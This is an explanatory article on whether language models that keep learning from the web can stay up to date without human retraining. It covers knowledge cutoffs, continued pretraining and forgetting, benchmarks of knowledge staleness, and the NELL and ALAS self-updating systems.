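# Can a language model that keeps learning from the web stay up to date without human retraining?

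## Why trained models fall behind, and what updating without people would mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts in its neural network. The weights stay fixed after training ends, but laws, prices, office-holders and software keep changing, so the model falls a little further behind every month.

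Whether a system could close that gap by itself, by collecting new web pages and training on them, depends on what "by itself" means and which parts of the work people do now.

### How developers make a model

Developers start with pretraining, in which they gather a very large body of text, run the network over it, and adjust the weights slightly after each batch of predictions so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a total of more than 10 trillion tokens of training text, from web crawls, partners, human writers and other models. The usual score for prediction is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each correct token. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of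 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

A pretrained model can continue a text but is an unreliable assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as a few thousand questions with good answers. Preference training comes next. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a similar aim but is simpler. It takes pairs of answers to the same question, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse, measured against a fixed copy of the starting model. For example, the better answer might admit not knowing a date that the worse one invents.

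Preference training mostly changes how a model behaves. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) likewise distinguishes alignment, which shapes preferences and behaviour, from continual learning, which updates knowledge. In practice, a company can update a model's behaviour without updating its knowledge. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the first year, and describes them as focused on personality and helpfulness.

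### Frozen weights and the knowledge cutoff

Developers freeze a model's weights once it is in service. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, gives two reasons. If feedback from chats changed the weights, malicious users could easily teach the model to be racist, and even well-meaning users would gradually erode its earlier training. In the same article, the computer scientist Yejin Choi also worries that the results of safety tests run before release may not hold for a model that keeps learning.

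A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a cutoff of January 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, so the model was more than four months behind at release. The company will not retire it before June 2027, when its knowledge will be over sixteen months old. Anthropic tells users in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that answers about anything after the cutoff may be inaccurate. A new version does not always have a later cutoff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated September, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a cutoff of June 2026, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists the same cutoff for its successor, Fable 5.2.

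Anthropic states a cutoff of May 2026 for Claude Opus 5, but its *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) puts the last data collection in July. Training sets combine many collections of different ages, and people keep writing about an event for months after it happens, so coverage of the most recent weeks is probably thin. The effective cutoff for a given subject may therefore be earlier than the stated one.

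### Adding knowledge after training

Developers can update a model without retraining it on everything it has already learned. The Transformer article also says they can't, and one of its readers objected to that claim. Continued pretraining resumes next-token prediction in an existing model, using large amounts of new raw text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* with six models with public weights, using web pages from after each model's cutoff.

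The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. A model that spends a week training on nothing but new programming manuals may get worse at history. Researchers have studied the effect since at least 1989, when McCloskey and Cohen described it (*The Finetuner's Fallacy*, 2026). The common remedy is replay, which means mixing older training data into each update, for instance one old page for every four new ones. Replay often works, according to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026). However, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports, citing earlier research, that too much replay limits how much the model can learn from the new material. Choosing the old pages uniformly at random also spends training on things the model would have kept anyway and can miss the ones it is about to lose, according to *When to Review* (2026).

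Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Most weights are in large tables of numbers. Ordinary training can change every number in a table W. LoRA instead learns two thin tables, B and A, which are multiplied together and added to W, so the model runs with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With sixteen columns in B and sixteen rows in A, LoRA trains only about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of that total. A company could keep one such addition for a fast-moving subject and replace it every month.

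Retrieval involves no training. When a user asks a question, a program finds documents and places them in the model's input, as when a chatbot searches the web for last night's football score. European law treats retrieval differently from training. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), a company must disclose what it trained a model on, but need not disclose retrieved input unless the model "actively learns" from it.

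### The six steps of an update, and who does them

An update loop is the repeated process of updating a model's knowledge. Software already does most of the work, while people mostly make decisions. The companies' own documents show roughly where those decisions occur when they release an updated model.

1. Collecting new pages. Crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot fetch public pages automatically. People decide what the crawlers must leave alone, such as paywalled pages, and arrange access to material that no crawler can reach. Anthropic has signed commercial licences and acquired physical texts.

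2. Selecting among them. Filters remove duplicates, poor writing and illegal material. People choose the filters and set the thresholds, and a small change can matter a great deal. Öncel and colleagues scored pages for educational quality. A minimum score of 4 left them 6 billion tokens, and a minimum of 3.5 left 40 billion from the same period.

3. Preparing training text. Raw pages can go straight into pretraining, but the later stages need worked examples. OpenAI generated some of these with its older models and had experienced professionals help create others. Anthropic engages workers through outside platforms to select preferred answers, among other tasks.

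4. Changing the weights. The computation needs little attention once it is running. Before that, engineers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. Öncel and colleagues tried between two and nine learning rates per model and reported the best. Staff at OpenAI also decide which reward signals to use and how much each should count.

5. Checking the result. Test suites produce scores for mathematics, coding, safety and so on. OpenAI's experts then spend time talking to the model, in what they call "vibe checks", and a small group of users tries it. Anthropic brings in outside evaluators too.

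6. Releasing it. People decide whether the new version replaces the old one, and whether to reverse the decision later. In the European Union they have paperwork as well. A provider that trains a released model further on data its public summary does not cover must update that summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant, under the rules in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

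An April 2025 update to GPT-4o helps show what human judgement adds. The update combined several changes, including "fresher data". It generally did well on the test suites and trial users liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it on the strength of the test and trial results. The new version turned out to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts, and the company began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. A release check based only on those results would also have approved the update. The people at OpenAI made the same mistake, but they had the testers' warning, and they could recognise the fault afterwards without a test designed to find it.

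### Three meanings of "without human retraining"

In the most modest sense of updating without people, nobody retrains the model because its weights never change, and it looks up new information instead. This is now ordinary practice. For example, Anthropic's instructions to Claude include a notice that US export controls led the company to suspend access to Fable 5 in June 2026 and that access returned on 1 July. These events happened after Claude's training cutoff, and Anthropic adds that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". A person wrote the notice, but a search engine can supply similar information with no person involved.

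Scheduled automatic updating is more ambitious. An automatic process changes the model's weights, say once a month, using rules, data filters and tests that people designed beforehand. Self-directed updating goes further, because the system itself decides what to learn, how to train and whether the result is good enough.

| | Looking things up | Scheduled automatic updating | Self-directed updating |
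|---|---|---|---|
| Do the weights change? | No | Yes, on a timetable | Yes, when the system decides |
| Who or what chooses the material? | A search for each question | Filters that people designed | The system |
| Who or what approves the new weights? | There are none | Tests that people designed | The system |

Suppose that tabkit, an imaginary software library (a package of code that other programs call on), renames its `load` function to `open_table` on a Monday. A model with web search can give the new name on Tuesday if the search finds the right page. A model updated on a monthly schedule can give it after the next run, if the filters kept the page, the model learned the name in training, and the new weights passed their tests. A self-directed system would have to detect that its knowledge of tabkit was out of date, decide that the change justified a training run, and find a way to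 check whether the run had worked.

"Yes" is already a fair answer on the first reading of the question, but it doesn't settle the other two. Most of the parts needed for scheduled updating exist, but it is unclear how well they work together without supervision. Öncel and colleagues recommend short, periodically repeated training runs, but they chose the data thresholds and learning rates themselves, so their experiments are evidence about the training step and much less about whether the whole loop can run unattended. There is little sign that the big companies run such a loop on their main models. In its template, the European Commission asks providers to indicate whether a model is "continuously trained" after its last data date, and neither OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5 mentions continuous training.

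Self-directed updating has the most demanding requirements. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer in early 2026 that a system able to learn as people do would have to collect its own training data from new experience, figure out what problem it was solving, and absorb the results without overwriting old memories. Liu thought existing methods still relied on people to feed the model neatly packaged data.

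### What staying current requires

Each reading needs a standard of success. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme from earlier research that sorts knowledge into three kinds: new knowledge to acquire, outdated knowledge to remove, and unchanging knowledge to retain. To stay current in a working field, a model must also be able to use what it knows in real tasks. Version 3 of the imaginary tabkit can illustrate each requirement.

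Learning new facts is the most obvious part of updating. Version 3 adds a function called `stream`, which reads files too large for the computer's memory, and the model has to learn the function's name, purpose and inputs.

Replacing changed facts is harder, because the old fact is already in the weights. `load` has become `open_table`, but years of tutorials use `load`, and on the day of the release almost nothing on the web uses the new name. Developers cannot easily target that one fact in a training run, and Wang and colleagues list the lack of precise control as a weakness of continual learning. The model also needs to keep the old name and associate each name with its version, because many projects will stay on version 2, where `load` is still correct.

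An update also has to preserve knowledge that is still correct. The `save` function works exactly as before, and an update that teaches the model about `stream` but damages its knowledge of `save` may leave users no better off. Researchers measure both acquisition, the share of test questions that an update turns from wrong to right, and forgetting, the share it turns from right to wrong. If an update fixes 20 answers out of 100 and breaks 12, reporting only the eight-point gain in accuracy would hide the 12 new errors.

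Finally, the model must use the knowledge. A user asks for a script that reads a huge sales file, corrects the dates and writes the result to disk, in a project on version 3. The script needs `stream`, must avoid `load`, and should call `save` as always. A model might answer a quiz question about each function correctly and still write `load`, since nearly all the tabkit code in its training data does. Tests of updating often include only quiz questions. Öncel and colleagues measured new knowledge with true/false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. Such questions are a reasonable way to check whether a model has learned a fact, but a weak guide to whether it will use that fact when it writes a program. For code, running the script against version 3 tests this directly.

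## How quickly models go out of date

Researchers measure how a model goes out of date mainly by computing its perplexity on texts from successive dates, or by asking it about events with known dates and counting the right answers.

The perplexity test measures how well a model predicts newspaper articles from each month, so it needs no questions. A model whose training data ends in 2019 would give a low probability to the word "lockdown" in an article from April 2020, and many such low probabilities raise its perplexity. In 2021 Lazaridou and colleagues found that the perplexity of Transformer-XL, an early language model, kept rising on text written after its training. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) recount this finding in *Are LLMs Prescient?* and point out two weaknesses of the test. It requires the probability that a model gives to each token, which companies often keep private, and a model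 with higher perplexity does not necessarily do worse at practical tasks.

### Questions made from each day's news

Dai and colleagues built Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions about the news. Each day a program picks six articles from CBS News, CNBC, CNN, Forbes and NPR, three at random and three from the most heavily reported topics. A language model summarises each article and drops any that report nothing new. For each remaining article, a model writes two true/false questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and two multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options.

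Finally, a language model scores every question from 0 to 2 on each of seven criteria, such as whether the answer is correct, whether anyone could have known it before the article appeared, and whether the wording reveals it. Questions that score at least 13 out of 14 are kept. One asks which of four named players will go on the injured list before the New York Mets' game on 29 May 2024.

The process produced 31,510 questions for January 2020 to December 2024, about 17 a day, none of them written by a person. Four people checked a sample of 60, and their consensus matched the model's decision to keep or reject a question in 85% of cases. However, their agreement with each other on whether a question was unanswerable before publication was only 0.02, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, so some answers may have been available in earlier news.

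Every question is phrased as a forecast. A model may have been trained on the answer if the event happened before its cutoff, but it has to predict later events from older knowledge. Its score on these later events therefore measures how well old knowledge supports a guess, which is not quite the same as how much of that knowledge is now wrong.

### How accuracy falls

Dai and colleagues tested eight models without giving them any articles. Average true/false accuracy fell from 64.7% at the start of the five years to 50.7% at the end, about the same as guessing. Average multiple-choice accuracy fell from 58.3% to 51.7%, where guessing would give 25%. Two models from the French company Mistral lowered the true/false average because they often declined to answer, which counted as an error, but accuracy still declines when the refusals are excluded.

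The yearly multiple-choice scores of four models show the pattern in more detail.

| Model and stated cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, September 2021 | 50.3% | 50.4% | 44.4% | 41.5% | 43.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, March 2023 | 52.4% | 54.2% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 70.6% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 56.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, April 2024 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 69.4% | 61.8% |

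Dai and colleagues found that accuracy declined gradually before the cutoff and, in many models, more steeply after it. GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy fell by an average of 4.2% a year before its cutoff and 18.5% a year after. However, across the two question formats and the five of eight models with stated cutoffs, the decline was steeper after the cutoff in only six of ten comparisons.

Harder questions are unlikely to fully explain the falling scores, because the models all answered the same questions and their largest losses came at different times. Among the five models with stated cutoffs, GPT-3.5 lost the most multiple-choice accuracy between 2021 and 2022 (six points), GPT-4 between 2022 and 2023 (ten points), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 2023 and 2024 (seven and a half points). Each had recently passed its cutoff. Llama 3 8B fits this pattern less well, because it passed its cutoff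 in March 2023 but lost less than three points that year.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score also declined slowly before its cutoff, falling eight points between 2021 and 2023, even though its training data supposedly covered those years in full.

### What access to articles changes

In another test, Dai and colleagues let the models read news before answering. They used a keyword search to pick the five most relevant articles from an archive and cut each to 512 words. The archive ended on a fixed date, or on the day before the event if that was earlier, so the models still had to make a forecast.

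Retrieving articles from more recent archives generally improved accuracy. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B did better on true/false questions when the archive ended closer to the event, and its accuracy dropped soon after each archive's end date. Llama 3 8B gained considerably from archives that extended well past its training cutoff, but it sometimes did worse with archives that ended before the cutoff than with no articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse with retrieval than without it, probably because irrelevant articles interfered with its use of knowledge from training. Accuracy still declined over the years with every archive.

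Dai and colleagues then gave each model the article each question came from. Accuracy approached 90%, but most models still did worse on more recent articles. The researchers attribute this to outdated representations, meaning that a model with old weights understands new text less well, and conclude that models need continued pretraining as well as retrieval. They may be right, but the same decline would appear if the later questions were more ambiguous.

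The retrieval results are also a poor guide to how well retrieval works in 2026. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the search matched keywords in a small set of outlets. The rules also deliberately hid the answer, whereas someone asking about yesterday's election would normally want the search to find the result.

### Why knowledge can end before the stated cutoff

A model's stated cutoff is a poor guide to the age of most of its training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) defined a model's effective cutoff for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. To find it, they collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, discarded the most extreme values, and averaged the rest by month.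 The month with the lowest average is the effective cutoff.

Models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from 2020, had the lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020. This was expected, because the Pile's copy of Wikipedia dates from that month. RedPajama, a later model, was trained on a copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from around the middle of 2019. Its knowledge of what Wikipedia covers was therefore almost four years older than the copy it was trained on.

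Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for the cause. Most of it came from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly publishes large snapshots of the web. A snapshot from 2023 contains many Wikipedia texts from as far back as 2016, because other websites copy articles and never update them. In RedPajama's training data, more than 80% of the Wikipedia texts were versions from before 2023. The developers of another model, Falcon, excluded Wikipedia's own site from their web data, but copies on other sites remained.

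Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it missed many of these copies. A program can treat two versions of an article as separate texts because they differ only in spacing or footnote numbers. Removing duplicates can also make a model's effective cutoff earlier. The Pile deliberately included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A version of the model Pythia trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff than the version trained with them, because older copies from the web made up a larger share of its training data.

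These models are old, and developers may have improved their filters since, but the underlying imbalance remains. In the crawls that Öncel and colleagues used for their 2026 experiments, only 30–40% of the web addresses were new. The crawler had already visited the rest, and their content may or may not have changed.

Thin coverage of recent events adds to the problem, as Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* In their example of a Californian wildfire, fewer articles give the latest number of injured than an earlier, outdated number, which makes the current number harder for a model to find. They put the articles in the model's input rather than training it on them, but a training set collected during the fire would have the same imbalance.

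One benchmark suggests that stated cutoffs remained unreliable in newer models. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week, and scored each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer. They then used an algorithm to divide the scores into periods with different averages, and treated sharp drops as likely training cutoffs.

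Scores for xAI's Grok 4 stayed at about 1.7 until late 2024 and then fell sharply, in line with its declared cutoff of November 2024. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a declared cutoff of July 2024, but its scores dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice. They averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Its declared cutoff was January 2025.

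Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been trained first on data up to early 2023 and later updated with less data. Another possible reason is that its developers trained it to decline uncertain questions about recent events, which would produce a similar drop even if it could have answered some of them correctly. Its refusals rose from 29% of questions in the earliest stretch to 47% in the middle one. Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help. Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021.

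### How old current models are at release

By late 2026 the leading companies were releasing models with fairly recent data. The cutoffs in the table below come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Claude Opus 5*, its pages for two older models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The launch date for GPT-6 Astra comes from Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Where a company gives only a month for the cutoff, the data's age runs from the last day of that month.

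| Model | Training data ends | Released | Age of newest knowledge at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 2.8 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4.2 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 1.8 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2.1 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4.1 months |

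OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a limited group of customers, so for most users it was older than the table suggests.

Anthropic also publishes a "reliable" cutoff, the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and dependable. For the three newest Claude models in the table, it falls in the same month as the end of the training data. For Claude Opus 4.5 it is May 2025, three months before the training data ends, so the model's reliable knowledge was almost six months old at release. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, was trained on data up to July 2025, but its reliable cutoff is five months earlier, in February. Haiku 4.5 was still in Anthropic's comparison of current models when Fable 5.1 came out, and by then its reliable knowledge was eighteen months old.

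Most of the ageing happens after release, since people go on using a model for a year or more.

### A changed limit in occupational health

The harm from old knowledge depends on whether the user can tell that it is old. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B whether a level of 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in factory workers called for intervention. The European Union had made 15 micrograms its limit in regulations of February 2024, after both the model's stated cutoff of December 2023 and its likely cutoff of October 2023, according to the benchmark. The model answered from American workplace standards, which have higher thresholds and protect workers less, and gave no sign that its information might be out of date.

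This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. The model's mistake may also be partly about place, since American and European limits can differ even when both are current. But the case illustrates a risk that news quizzes miss. A question about last week's election obviously requires recent information, so a model can decline it or search the web, but nothing in a question about blood lead suggests that the answer changed a few months ago. A proper test of models' medical knowledge would take many revised recommendations, note the date of each revision, and check whether models gave the old advice or the new.

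### How staleness builds up

A simple formula helps separate how often a model gets updates from how much it learns from them. The numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real field.

Suppose that each fact in a field changes at random at an average rate of λ times a year. The probability that a fact has not changed after *a* years is e^(−λ*a*), so a frozen model whose knowledge is *a* years old is wrong about roughly 1 − e^(−λ*a*) of the facts. If λ is 0.3, or three changes a year for every ten facts, the model is wrong about 26% of them after one year and 45% after two. At that rate, a model with the same training cutoff and release date as Claude Fable 5 would be wrong about 10% of them at release and a third a year later, which is the earliest that Anthropic may retire Fable 5. λ is close to zero for the boiling points of common liquids but may be well above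 0.3 for a software library that changes quickly.

Now suppose that updates come constantly, but the model absorbs only a share s of the changes. A fact is stale if it has changed at least once and the model missed the latest change. The probability of at least one change after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), and the probability of a miss is 1 − s, so the stale share is (1 − s)(1 − e^(−λt)). If s = 0.6, this gives 18% after two years, compared with 45% for the frozen model. Over time, however, almost every fact changes at least once, so the stale share approaches 1 − s, or 40%.

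Less frequent updates add the changes that have occurred since the latest run. The next table gives the long-run results for λ = 0.3.

| Updates | Share of changes absorbed | Stale just after an update | Stale just before the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| Monthly | 60% | 40% | 41% |
| Constant | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Yearly | 90% | 10% | 33% |

Updating a model monthly instead of yearly is worthwhile, but updating more often than that gains almost nothing. A model that updates yearly and absorbs 90% of changes is more up to date, even just before its next update, than one that updates constantly and absorbs 60%.

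The calculation assumes that once the model misses a change, it will keep missing it until the fact changes again. If each monthly run had a 60% chance of catching a change that earlier runs had missed, the model would absorb 94% of changes within three runs, and running more often would help a great deal. Real systems probably fall between these two cases. Some changes get more coverage over time, and a later run picks them up. Others stay on a few pages that a filter rejects, or among hundreds of old copies that contradict them, and more frequent runs will keep missing those.

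## Systems that read the web and train themselves

Few systems have run the whole update loop, from reading web pages to retraining the program, and reported how much they learned, so it is hard to estimate how many changes such a loop picks up in practice. One of the earliest such systems was the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which started in January 2010.

### The Never-Ending Language Learner

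Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University designed NELL to run day and night, collecting facts from web pages and using those facts to get better at finding more. Unlike a modern language model, NELL kept its knowledge as separate entries in a database, such as the fact that Will Smith starred in *Seven Pounds*.

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) describe the first version of the system in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*. They gave it 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team, with 10 to 15 correct examples of each. It read 500 million English web pages and the results of its own web searches.

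Four programs proposed new entries. One looked at the phrases around known entries. If known cities often follow "mayor of", other names that follow it are probably cities too. Another searched lists and tables, since a name listed among known birds is probably a bird. A third used the form of the words, such as the ending "peak" for mountains. The last inferred new facts from existing ones, for example that an athlete plays in their team's league.

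A separate program accepted a proposal only if one of the other programs gave it a probability above 0.9 or at least two gave it weaker support. The phrase-finding program calculated the probability as 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of trusted phrases that pointed to the entry, so an entry needed at least four phrases to be accepted on that program's support alone. The programs then retrained on the larger database, and the cycle began again.

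In 67 days NELL accepted 242,453 entries. The researchers checked 100 random entries from each third of the run and found that 90% were correct in the first third, 71% in the second and 57% in the last. Some decline was to be expected because the easiest facts come first, and the rest came from errors that led to more errors.

NELL had correctly listed "cookies" as a baked good, but on the web the word often means the small files that websites store in a browser. Pages about browsers mention cookies that "are enabled in" a browser, so the phrase-finding program began treating "X are enabled in" as a sign of baked goods and proposed "persistent cookies", a type of browser file. The word-form program had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" are baked goods, so it supported the proposal, and NELL accepted it. Requiring two programs to agree helps only if they make different mistakes, and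 here the same ambiguous word misled both. NELL's first version also never removed an entry after accepting it.

A New York Times article, reposted by the blog Moral Machines (2010), describes how one of NELL's errors led to another. NELL had classed Internet cookies as baked goods and had read "I deleted my Internet cookies". When it then read "I deleted my files", it classed files as baked goods too. Mitchell called the result an "avalanche of mistakes".

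Spam corrupted NELL's category for card games. NELL read so many online casino ads that it classified strings like "deposit casino bonuses free online list" as card games. In samples of 25 entries from each third of the run, the share that were correct fell from 40% to 20% to zero, while the number of entries accepted rose from 584 in the first third to 2,472 in the last.

During the 67 days, people only approved or rejected the inference rules that NELL proposed, which took a few minutes. They approved 92% of the rules. From June 2010, the researchers also spent about five minutes on each category and relation every two weeks, correcting blatant errors. That comes to about fifteen hours every two weeks for the original 178 categories and relations, though Carnegie Mellon's *NELL* describes it as a few minutes' work. Visitors to the project's website later joined in. Over roughly the first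 800 cycles, people reported 85,088 errors, or nearly 1,500 a month.

The decline eventually stopped. By July 2017 the database contained about 117 million entries, although only 3.8 million had high confidence. The researchers also tested how well NELL could read after training on its database from twelve dates between 2010 and 2016, leaving out anything that people had corrected. Accuracy generally improved with the later databases. But the later databases also reflected the researchers' new reading programs and tens of thousands of human corrections, so the improvement is weak evidence that such a system can correct itself.

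Mitchell could find the entry for Internet cookies in NELL's database, correct it and restart the learning. This was an advantage over neural networks such as language models, where a false fact has no entry to delete because many weights store it jointly.

NELL was also not designed to stay current. The first version could not record when a fact was true, and the researchers counted outdated facts, such as the name of a team's former coach, as correct. For tabkit, the imaginary software library, NELL could have collected both `load` and `open_table` without recording which one still works.

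### How ALAS works

A more recent system, ALAS (Autonomous Learning Agent System; Atreja, 2025), applies the idea to a language model's weights. It connects existing services into a loop that researches a subject on the web, writes training questions about it, fine-tunes a model and tests the result. It uses OpenAI's Deep Research to read the web and OpenAI's fine-tuning service to change the weights. ALAS is simpler than SEAL, another 2025 method, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to write its own training examples.

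A person first names a domain, such as the features added to Python in versions 3.10 to 3.12. A language model with web access then plans a curriculum of topics, each with a summary, prerequisites, learning objectives and a difficulty level. One topic might be exception groups, which Python 3.11 introduced so that a program can report several errors together.

For each topic, a research agent looks for several independent sources, preferably official documentation, and writes questions with answers and citations. One question is about what exception groups allow, while others require the model to apply or combine facts. The system keeps the question types roughly balanced. Software removes near-duplicates, unsafe content and citations to websites on a list of poor sources. It also records each example's source and date. The first Python round had 100 training examples, with 10 questions on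 each of 10 topics.

Fine-tuning makes one to three passes over those examples. Another language model then grades the updated model's answers to test questions. It compares them with reference answers, first for factual correctness, then for completeness and clarity.

ALAS pairs each of the model's wrong answers with the reference answer and uses DPO to train the model to prefer the reference. Atreja uses this step to correct errors that remain after fine-tuning on the material. The system then repeats the test.

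ALAS replaces the current model only if the new one scores at least one percentage point higher on the test questions and loses no more than a set margin on any guarded topic, such as the fundamentals of the language. Atreja gives no figure for that margin. If the new model fails, ALAS keeps the old one and plans more work on the weak topics.

The planner then revises the curriculum. It assigns more training on topics where accuracy is below 90% and adds more advanced topics after the model masters the earlier ones. In one description, the loop stops when a round adds no more than one percentage point or the budget runs out. In another, it continues as long as any topic is below 90%, so the system could keep training on a topic it cannot learn until the budget is gone. Each fine-tuning run costs tens of dollars.

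### The objective function

Atreja expresses the aim of each round as a formula. The new weights are the values of Θ that minimise

L_SFT(Θ; Dₜ) + λ_DPO · L_DPO(Θ; Pₜ) + λ_reg · R(Θ; Θₜ)

where t is the number of the round, Dₜ is the set of questions with answers, Pₜ is the set of preference pairs, and Θₜ stands for the weights at the start of the round.

L_SFT is the loss for supervised fine-tuning on the questions and answers, typically the logarithm of the model's perplexity on the reference answers.

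L_DPO is the loss on the preference pairs. For a question x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, it is

−log σ(β(log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)))

Here p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1 and the log probability is −20 for the reference answer and −10 for the wrong one, the loss is about 1.31. It falls to 0.69 when the two answers are equally probable, and keeps falling as the reference answer becomes more probable than the wrong one. Standard DPO also compares the new model with the starting model, which discourages the new model from drifting far from it. Atreja's formula omits this comparison.

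R is a penalty for losing abilities the model had before the round. The two λs weight DPO and the penalty relative to fine-tuning. A high λ_reg would protect old knowledge but limit how much the model could learn.

ALAS runs ordinary fine-tuning and then DPO instead of minimising the formula's three terms together, so the formula describes the goal better than the computation. Atreja never defines R or describes a training step that uses it, and lists replay as future work. Any protection against forgetting therefore comes from the guarded topics in the promotion rule, but the algorithm in the paper's appendix omits that rule.

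### How far the ALAS results can be trusted

Atreja tested ALAS in three domains. The security questions were about CVEs, which are publicly catalogued software vulnerabilities.

| Domain | Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python 3.10–3.12 | 50 | about 15% | 90%, after two rounds |
| Security vulnerabilities, 2024–25 | 40 | 0–10% | about 85%, after one round |
| Academic trends, 2025 | 10 | Poor | 8 of 10 answers specific |

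The first two gains are too large to be chance. If 45 of 50 answers are right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, far above the starting score. It is less clear what the questions measured.

The Python features may not have been new to the model. Atreja names the 14 April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 for fine-tuning, and OpenAI lists that model's knowledge cutoff as June 2024. Python 3.10 came out in October 2021 and version 3.12 in October 2023, so GPT-4.1's training data probably covered all of these features. However, the paper also describes a starting model that knew Python only up to version 3.9 and mentions GPT-4.1 as an example, so the 15% score may have come from a different model.

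If the model was GPT-4.1, such a low score is surprising. The questions may have been obscure, or the grader may have rejected correct answers that left out details given in the reference. In the second case, fine-tuning could have raised the score partly by teaching the model what kind of answer the grader accepted. The security test is more convincing on this point, because the 2025 vulnerabilities came after GPT-4.1's cutoff and the questions asked for precise facts such as the affected versions.

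Both tests relied on questions from the same pipeline as the training examples. Suppose a popular blog post gives the wrong name for tabkit's new function, and ALAS uses the post for both a training answer and a reference answer. The model then learns the wrong name and is marked correct for giving it. Consulting several sources makes this less likely, but the weakness is the same as in NELL, where agreement between programs could hide a shared mistake.

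It is also unclear whether the model is tested on its training data. Atreja describes test questions that do not appear in the training set, but the algorithm in the appendix grades the model on the training set itself. In either case, DPO then trains the model on the reference answers to questions it missed. If the final test reuses those questions, its score partly measures whether the model remembers answers it has just seen.

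People checked 5% of the grader's decisions, or two or three answers on a 50-question test. Atreja does not report how often the people and the grader agreed.

A one-point threshold is too low for tests of this size. One question out of 50 is worth two points, so a single extra correct answer can get a new model promoted if the guarded topics hold up. If two equally good models each had a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of each other, the new one would score at least one question higher about 43% of the time. In practice, both models would tend to miss the same questions, which lowers that figure, but a loop that runs every week would still sometimes replace its model because of chance differences in scores.

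Atreja reports no measurements of forgetting, so the model could have lost other knowledge while it learned about exception groups. The paper also doesn't give the accuracy of a model that looks up the answers. Atreja grants that a strong retrieval system "can answer many current questions", but objects that it is slower, needs outside access and leaves the model itself unchanged. Those are reasons to train the knowledge into the model, but without a score for retrieval, we can't tell whether training gave better answers.

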